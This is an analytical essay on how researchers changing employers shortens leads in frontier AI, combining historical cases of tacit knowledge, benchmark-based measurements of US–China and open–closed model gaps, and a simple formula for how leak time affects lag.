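# Researcher Mobility and How Long a Lead in Frontier AI Lasts

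## What a lead is and what a researcher carries to a rival

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a larger number of companies in the United States, China and Europe are some distance behind. A lead is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching it, usually measured in months for large AI models. Governments and investors watch leads. People concerned with AI safety do too, because a developer that is a year ahead can spend some of that year testing its system, while one that is a few weeks ahead may feel it doesn't have time to.

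Frontier AI researchers often change employers. When one leaves the leading company for a competitor, they take some of its knowledge with them, and the lead may shrink. How much it shrinks depends on what a person can carry and on whether the competitor would soon have learned it another way.

### Whose lead, and over whom

Writers on AI use "lead" for three gaps that have different causes. One company can lead another, as OpenAI did for some months after releasing o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. One country can lead another, which in practice means comparing the best American model with the best Chinese one. Closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, can lead open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

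The national gap and the open-weight gap are easy to confuse because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, treats Chinese companies and open-model companies as separate sets of followers with a large overlap. The distinction matters because the open-weight gap can widen when a company stops releasing its weights, even if no one's knowledge has changed. Meta's chief executive, for example, published a defence of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed successor.

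A job move may affect some of these leads and not others. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may shorten one company's lead without changing the American lead over China. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to Beijing may shorten the American lead, and may also shorten the lead of closed models over open ones if the new employer publishes its models' weights.

### What goes into a frontier model

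A developer needs compute, the computation used to train, test and run AI systems. It also needs data, such as text, code, worked examples and practice problems, and methods, meaning the model's design and training recipe. It needs a team that has trained models at the largest scale before, because those runs go wrong in ways that small ones do not.

Researchers who move to a rival cannot take their employer's compute with them. This matters a good deal if Epoch AI is right that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Data files belong to the employer, and taking them is theft, but researchers will remember which sources helped and how the team cleaned the data. They can also easily remember methods and use them at the new company.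 A rival that hires one researcher gets only part of a team, and that person may have been good at the work partly because of their colleagues.

A researcher can carry some of the value of a leader's compute to a rival. Most of what AI companies spend on compute goes on experiments, and the result of an experiment can often be stated in a sentence. A researcher who remembers that an approach looked promising in small models but failed in large ones can save a new employer the cost of testing it. However, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so whatever has reached them from the frontier has not removed their need to experiment.

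### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is written down in papers, code or documents, and a stranger can use it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down and that others learn mainly by working with them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same distinction in a 1995 argument about nuclear weapons, which became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They described tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated completely explicitly". This covers both knowledge that could be made explicit but hasn't been and knowledge that perhaps cannot be, and AI has examples of both.

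Knowledge of which experiments failed may be the most valuable thing a recruit brings to a rival company. It can be written down, and a company may well have it all in an internal document, but outsiders lack it because companies have little reason to publish their failures. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) calls this sort of thing concealed knowledge and finds it philosophically uninteresting.

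Know-how for keeping a large training run stable can be partly written down. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes notable instability while training a very large mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing network sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model. DeepSeek fixed this by computing the routing decisions ahead of time, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer updated in sync, and by limiting certain internal values, keeping one set between -10 and 10 and another from rising above 10. It published both fixes although it could not fully explain why either helps, so a developer can choose to codify this kind of know-how before it has a theory for it. An engineer who worked on the run would still know things the paper leaves out, such as what the early signs of trouble looked like.

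A researcher also carries judgement about which research directions deserve the compute. A laboratory may have a hundred ideas but the means to test only ten at scale. Researchers call the ability to pick well "taste", and it is hard to see how a document could convey it.

Nobody has measured how much frontier AI knowledge is tacit. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls it "highly tacit and fast-moving", but the paper, which studies graduates entering firms, assumes this rather than showing it. Whether knowledge is tacit matters legally, because a court could protect a list of failed experiments but not a researcher's taste. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law may stop a departing employee from disclosing specific information, but do not stop the employee from leaving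 with expertise and general insight.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The best-known evidence that passing on know-how requires personal contact comes from a study of physicists who built the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, having run it in secret since 1968. At the time of the announcement, nobody else had got much beyond half an atmosphere. The laser was small and cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the North American laboratories from which they had learned.

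Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports, though several had tried. One member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to prove the work was done but never enough for anyone else to do it. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a working laser. Two attempts failed when the teacher "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

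Some of this was secrecy. Scientists who felt they were in competition would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. Transfers also failed between people who were trying to help, because the builders did not know which features of their own laser mattered. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of their lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratory that had found the job impossible lost perhaps six months and £2,000.

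In the study, only four of the twelve links through which the technique spread involved a person moving for any length of time, on a fellowship, a student placement or a spell of work at the source laboratory. The rest were visits and telephone calls. The study is therefore good evidence that contact spreads a technique, but much weaker evidence that hiring does. The Canadian inventors' lead on the more advanced version of the laser was also short regardless of what anyone carried to a rival. According to a footnote, one British laboratory and one French one were no more than six months behind, and Collins offers them as a sign that a laboratory might reinvent the device without even reading about it.

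Collins later followed a harder case. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when set vibrating, and Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow scientist spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurement still failed. It succeeded in June 1999, after the same scientist returned for another week. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. The visits had convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian result was real long before they reproduced it, so they kept trying. A recruit from a leading AI company may bring the same sort of confidence, because knowing that a stalled approach eventually works gives a rival a reason to keep funding it.

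### Copying the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons, where copying had far larger stakes and enormous resources behind it. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, but they still counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. For the rest they relied on judgement, which younger designers learned by working beside older ones. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up.

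The history of how the bomb spread is better evidence than the interviews, because many interviewees had an interest in opposing a ban on nuclear testing. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but no member of the American project joined the Soviet one. The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory, and they wrote a working manual from memory, but the British copy still took five years.

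Britain had experienced people and the Soviet Union had only documents, yet Britain took longer, which is awkward for the view that people matter most. MacKenzie's explanation is that Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while the British project had less money and had to compete with other parts of government for skilled staff. The British veterans had also seen only parts of the work, and knew more about the finished bomb than about how to make it. Both countries had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The comparison suggests that know-how is of little use without resources, which is close to what Epoch AI concludes about compute.

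The chapter describes other limits to its argument. Knowing that a bomb is possible removes much of a newcomer's doubt. People can learn some of the same skills by working on civilian nuclear power or conventional explosives, and a government can buy equipment that the first designers had to invent. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb took that step faster than the Americans had.

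### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Lasers and bombs are physical objects, and a copy made elsewhere can fail for reasons nobody can see. A trained AI model is a file, so anyone who obtains it and the computers to run it has the working product without needing its developers' skills. Tacit knowledge therefore matters much less for using the current model than for building the next one.

AI methods also exist mostly as code, which is one of the most explicit forms of knowledge, and a team can test an idea on a small model within days. The largest training runs are an exception because they are too expensive to repeat at will. Weapons designers had a limited number of tests, which destroyed their instruments. Rival AI teams also start with more in common. Their members read the same papers and often come from the same university groups, and Collins found that a laboratory with more of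 the relevant expertise needed fewer visits.

Rivals catch up quickly in AI, which is the clearest sign that its know-how is easier to pass on than know-how in weapons design. If it were as hard to pass on, leads would last for years. Another difference helps the leader and may grow in importance. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to rely increasingly on their own best models to speed up research, and an employee who resigns has to leave those models behind.

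### Routes to a rival

Knowledge can reach a competitor in at least these ways:

- Hiring: the competitor recruits someone who worked on the leader's model.
- Informal talk: researchers at different companies gossip.
- Papers: a developer publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did with its two fixes.
- Released weights: the competitor downloads an open-weight model, studies it and builds on it.
- Model outputs: the competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation.
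- Theft: an intruder or insider takes files, as in a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of its AI development.
- Independent rediscovery: the competitor gets there by its own experiments, sometimes spurred by the news that it is possible.

Knowledge reaches rivals by several routes at once, so the share that now travels by hiring is a poor guide to how hiring affects a lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company finds an improvement in January. A rival could learn it from a recruit in May, from papers and gossip by July, or from its own experiments by October. Without the recruit, the rival would learn it only two months later, even though the recruit would have supplied all of the knowledge. With or without the recruit, the rival must then train a model, for which Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative assumption. Leaders also hire from followers, so a freeze on job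 moves would set them back too. Measuring the effect of hiring therefore means estimating how much longer a lead would last if people stopped changing jobs, which nobody can observe.

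## How large the gaps between developers are

Several organisations have measured how long leads in frontier AI now last. Most have compared American models with Chinese ones, or closed models with open-weight ones. Their estimates range from about six weeks to 14 months, largely because they use different tests and count the months differently.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs, on which researchers score AI models. No single benchmark can measure the gaps between developers for long, because its scores only separate models that fall between failing nearly every task and solving nearly every task. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from psychological testing called item response theory.

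The simplest form of the method gives every model a capability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50 percent chance of solving it. One more unit of capability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two units raise it to 88 percent. A program finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. Two models tested on different tests can then be placed on the same scale, as long as enough other models were given both tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses this form.

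Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a variant based on the total score on each benchmark instead of results on single tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains that Epoch estimates the capability a model needs to score 50 percent on each benchmark and how steeply scores climb around that point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

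The difference in score between two models on a given day is a vertical gap. People who care about leads want the horizontal gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Take Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table, while GPT-5.4 Pro, the highest-scoring American model in the table released by that date, scored 157.7. The vertical gap was about six points, and there are at least three ways to turn it into months:

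- Divide by the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so six points is a little over five months.
- Look back for the last day on which the American frontier was no better. The American record stood at about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 would have matched the frontier the day before, so it was five months behind.
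- Count from the release of the model it matched. Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025, so it was more than eight months behind.

The same scores therefore support both a five-month and an eight-month gap. All of these figures are also based on past results. The time the follower will need to match today's leader has to be forecast, and it can be a good deal longer.

### The American lead over China

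Epoch AI applied the look-back method to every day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) scored models on a scale fitted to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber attack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should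 solve it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's published results showed V4 Pro performing level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The next strong Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A model's lag can vary by skill. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

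### Open-weight models

The gap between open-weight and closed models looks smaller. Epoch AI put it at an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026. The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace.

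Since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, the lenient test probably accounts for part of the difference between Epoch's seven-month gap for China and its three- or four-month gap for open models. Comparing the two figures therefore partly means comparing two statistical rules.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the gap between open and closed models in cyber skills alone, where it has narrowed. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. It also tested them on simulated company networks, where a model must chain many steps into a full attack. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on one of the networks it got only as far as a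 model nearly seven months older. UK AISI's earlier internal tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, had shown a lag of six to ten months.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that the closed models of April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it has seen, and that these results don't show whether open models will repeat them as quickly.

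### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days people disagreed about whether the American lead still existed. The model ranked first in a web page design test based on people's preferences, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in the previous six weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described the launch as the end of a commanding advantage. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that it had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

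Broader tests gave a less dramatic picture. The analyst scaling01 used preliminary results to estimate a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Using a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 got a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but objected that this index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90 percent. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi guessed that the overall gap was six months, and at least four.

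The gap in cyber skills was also wide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on attacking known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step network attack, the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and GLM-5.2 step 11, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment does not estimate the lag in months, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on a single benchmark.

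Kimi K3 was at the frontier in web design but well behind it in mathematics and cyber attack, so "China has caught up" and "China is five months behind" were both defensible in July, for different skills. scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April 2026. If Chinese models as a whole stayed on trend, they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. On Moonshot's own trend, the lag would be about eight and a half months. The backward-looking gap on the same index was only about five months.

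### How 2.7 percent can be several months

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, about 40 points higher than the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0.

These ratings come from people who vote between two models' answers, and the scale is like the one used for chess players. A 40-point lead means voters prefer the stronger model about 56 percent of the time. The gap as a percentage of the leader's rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent without any model changing. Epoch's index also has no natural zero, and its eight-point gap is about 5 percent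 of the leader's score but corresponds to between four and seven months. The percentage doesn't account for how fast the leader gains points, which is what matters.

On Stanford's measure the gap had actually widened. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by only 0.4 percent.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, reported that Chinese models trailed US models by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A falling percentage may mean that followers are catching up, or that the tests have become too easy. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were within three points of each other on all three mathematics benchmarks because both scored close to full marks.

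### Gaps among the American companies

Published measurements mostly compare countries, but a leading company's nearest rival is usually American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The gaps between them can be calculated from Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates. For four models that set a new high on the index, the table below gives the number of months until each of the other companies released a model within one point of it.

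| New high (score) | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 (147.3) | set the high | 2 | 5.5 | 12 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | set the high | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (153.5) | 1 | set the high | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 (155.9) | set the high | 0.5 | same day | 2 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic matched each other within four months in every case but one: Anthropic took five and a half months to match o3. Chinese companies took about eight months to come within a point of GPT-5 and, on scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3, a little over five months to come within a point of GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's lead over Google or Anthropic therefore ran out before its lead over Chinese companies.

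This is the pattern one would expect if job moves shorten leads, since the three companies recruit from the same pool of people. But all three also have enormous amounts of compute, which could explain the pattern without anyone changing jobs. Meta is a useful check, because it too is a rich American company that can hire from the others, and it took about as long as the Chinese developers to match GPT-5. (All four of its figures come from one model, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, so the fall from 12 months to two isn't a trend.)

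These gaps are also small compared with the errors in the scores. Epoch's range for GPT-5.2, about 151 to 161, contains the best estimates for nearly every leading model of that winter. Scores also change when Epoch adds data. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the December 2025 version and 146.5 in the May 2026 version, a difference equivalent to about a month and a half of progress. The index can support the claim that the three leaders are within a few months of each other, but it can't reliably show which was ahead in a given month.

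The ranking also depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on almost the same path in July 2026, while Google had already fallen behind the Chinese developers.

### What the measurements miss

A developer can train its model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally good at other work, and fair evidence suggests that followers do this more than leaders. On a public software-repair benchmark, whose problems anyone can study, GLM-5.2 was only six points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it was 36 points behind. PortBench may be harder and so spread the models out more, but Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and on PortBench it was 19 points below Opus 4.8. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected that Kimi K3's brittleness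 came from tuning to benchmarks, though as a co-founder of Anthropic he isn't a neutral judge. The Decoder raises distillation as another possible reason for Kimi K3's uneven results.

Outsiders cannot check private tests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China, so a sceptic may wonder whether it chose tests that favour American models. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which partly answers this worry. The evidence for the result is still rather thin. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on most of the nine benchmarks, and most of its deficit came from three: PortBench, a cyber benchmark and a set of abstract puzzles. The cyber benchmark and the puzzles were each the only test in their field, so each received a fifth of the weight, and CAISI had to estimate the cyber score from a sample of the tasks. A different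 but reasonable choice of tests could have changed the figure by some months.

UK AISI, another country's institute, also found open models several months behind on its own tests. This makes a purely national bias less likely, at least for cyber skills.

Outsiders also can't test a model that a company hasn't released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected organisations got it. The public didn't get a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, until June. An index that relied on public models would have dated this advance more than three months late. Similarly, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April.

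Followers also delay releasing their models, so the true gap depends on the difference between their delay and the leaders'. scaling01 thinks that American companies test for safety more thoroughly and that this could add another month to the gap. The delay matters particularly for hiring, because a researcher who leaves in March takes what the company knew in March, including what it learned from models that outsiders will not see until June. The lead that hiring can shorten is therefore longer than the published figures when measured from the time models are completed.

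Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a seven-month lag now represents nearly twice as large a capability gap as it did in 2023. A follower that stays seven months behind is also improving about twice as fast as it used to. When guessing Kimi K3's lag, thezvi also noted that more progress now happens in each month.

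### The compute gap and the November 2026 chip rule

The gap between countries is much larger in compute than in scores. Stanford's AI Index counted 5,427 AI data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025. The investment comparison leaves out Chinese government funds, which the report put at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023.

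Epoch AI's estimates for single models show that compute and capability are only loosely connected. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, a figure Epoch labels speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4 × 10^24, less than a hundredth as many. It was released five months later and scored within a point of Grok 4 on the May 2026 version of the index. Either DeepSeek had much better methods or it gained a lot from other people's work, through papers, hiring or distillation. xAI may also have used its compute poorly, since GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth as much.

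These estimates cover the training of one model and leave out the experiments behind it. Chinese companies have also obtained more computing power than they can legally import. Some have rented American chips in data centres abroad, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data that suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required suppliers to get a licence before renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports possible delays at two Chinese developers, citing unnamed people who know their plans. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more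 if it loses overseas computing entirely. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The rule could push the launch into 2027.

A longer interval between releases lengthens the lag even if each new model is as good as it would have been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models are always five months behind on the day they come out. The lag grows by a month every month until the next release. With releases every six months, it climbs from five months to 11 and averages eight. With releases every 12 months, it climbs to 17 and averages 11. Doubling the interval would add three months to the average lag. The increase would probably be larger for a company short of compute, because it will also build weaker models.

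Figures from September and October predate the rule and don't show such an effect. In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at a record low of around 3 percent. By late November, forecasts were more pessimistic. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a possible lag of up to nine months, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* gave an even gloomier forecast of the combined effect of the chip rule and the distillation crackdown.

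China's lag may grow by less than Moonshot's, because it depends on the best Chinese model at the time, whoever made it. Gul points out that dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models. One of them, the food delivery company Meituan, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, which the American rule doesn't cover.

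## A model of how movement shortens a lead

Economists have long counted job moves among the ways knowledge leaves the company that paid for it. Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A company that sells a discovery to one customer therefore loses its monopoly, because the customer can reproduce it. A company that keeps the discovery to itself still reveals part of it by using it, and its staff can leave. "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information," Arrow wrote. He expected the law to be only a partial barrier, because it is hard to define where one item of information ends and a similar one begins.

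Arrow also noticed that a buyer cannot tell what a secret is worth before hearing it, and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. Hiring partly avoids this problem, because a rival can pay for a researcher's future work without agreeing on a price for each thing the researcher knows.

The new employer must also be able to use what the recruit knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability comes largely from what the firm already knows, and so from its own past research. They doubted that a firm could acquire it simply by hiring, because new technical staff take considerable time to settle in and need colleagues who are competent in the field and know how the firm works. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may never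 again be able to use new ideas, which they called "lockout". On this view, a recruit from OpenAI is worth far more to Google than to a company that has never trained a large model.

### The lag formula

A simple model can illustrate how much researcher movement shortens a lead, though several of its inputs are guesses. It has one leader and one follower, each measured by effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A method that gets the same result from half the compute doubles effective compute.

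The leader's compute grows at rate c and the efficiency of its methods at rate a. Both are natural logarithms of yearly growth, so if compute grows fivefold a year, c = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The follower always has 1/k of the leader's compute. It gets each of the leader's improvements after an average delay of T years, the leak time. If the leader starts with effective compute E₀, then after t years the two have:

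Leader: E₀ × e^((c + a)t)

Follower: (E₀ / k) × e^(ct + a(t − T))

The lag, L, is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Setting the follower's effective compute at time t equal to the leader's at time t − L gives:

L = (ln k + aT) / (c + a)

The numerator is the gap in effective compute, where ln k comes from the follower having less compute and aT from it having older methods. The denominator is the leader's speed, so a given gap equals fewer months when the leader is progressing faster.

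Training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A common estimate for progress in methods is threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling price of running open models. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), lists these estimates alongside a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

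With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. For a follower with a third of the leader's compute and a leak time of six months:

L = (1.10 + 1.10 × 0.5) / (1.61 + 1.10) ≈ 0.61 years, or 7.3 months

The table gives the lag in months for other cases.

| Follower's compute | T = 0 | T = 4 months | T = 6 months | T = 12 months |
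|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| One third | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| One tenth | 10.2 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 15.1 |

Each month cut from T shortens the lag by a/(c + a) = 0.41 months, or about 12 days. The lag shortens by less than a month because better methods account for only part of the follower's progress, and its growing compute accounts for the rest.

A leak time of a year would not be unusual in other industries. In a 1985 paper using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that details of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year. For AI companies with equal compute, the model gives a lag of 2.4 months if the leak time is six months. This fits the finding that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually match each other within four months. But any leak time under about ten months would also fit, so this is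 a weak test of the model.

The efficiency figure is the least certain input. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates from threefold to 20-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Across that range, the lag of a follower with a third of the compute falls only from 7.5 months at twofold to 6.6 at 50-fold. The reduction in lag from each month cut from the leak time changes much more, from 0.3 months to 0.7.

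Growth in compute is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so the computing power Anthropic can buy is growing roughly sixfold a year and OpenAI's roughly 4.5-fold. The growth rate used in this model falls between the two.

### Adding the other routes

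A follower can learn the same improvement from a paper or from a recruit, and the leak time, T, depends on whichever comes first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an improvement would take six months on average to reach the follower through papers alone and 12 months through recruits alone. These times correspond to rates of two a year and one a year. If the two routes work independently, and each is as likely to deliver an improvement that hasn't yet leaked in one week as in the next, the rates add up to three a year. T is then four months on average, and a third of the improvements arrive with a recruit.

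If all movement stops, the rate falls to two a year and T rises from four months to six. The lead lengthens by 0.41 times two months, or about 0.8 months. For a follower with a third of the compute, the lag grows from 6.5 months to 7.3, an increase of an eighth, even though recruits had brought a third of the knowledge. With Epoch AI's range for efficiency growth, the increase is between 0.6 and 1.4 months.

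This calculation treats every improvement alike, but papers convey methods much better than they convey tacit knowledge, such as judgement about what to try next. Suppose that a quarter of the leader's gains depend on tacit knowledge, which reaches the follower at a rate of only 0.5 a year without recruits. The average leak time is then five months with movement and 10.5 months without it, so stopping movement lengthens the lead by 2.2 months instead of 0.8. Tacit knowledge accounts for nearly three quarters of the increase in average leak time. The effect of hiring may therefore depend mostly on a small set of things that are hard to learn any other way.

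### When movement would matter much more

Hiring would have a larger effect if the other routes closed. If companies stopped publishing, kept quiet and blocked distillation, a follower that could not hire would have to rediscover most improvements. Hiring would also matter more if compute stopped growing, whether because of a chip shortage or an international agreement. Better methods would then be the only source of progress (c = 0), and every month of leak time would add a full month to the lag. The table shows how many months stopping all movement would add to the lead, with recruits leaking improvements at a rate of one a year in every case.

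| Rate of other routes | Growth in compute | T with movement | T without | Added lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | fivefold a year | 4 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 a year | none | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 a year | fivefold a year | 8 | 24 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 a year | none | 8 | 24 | 16 |

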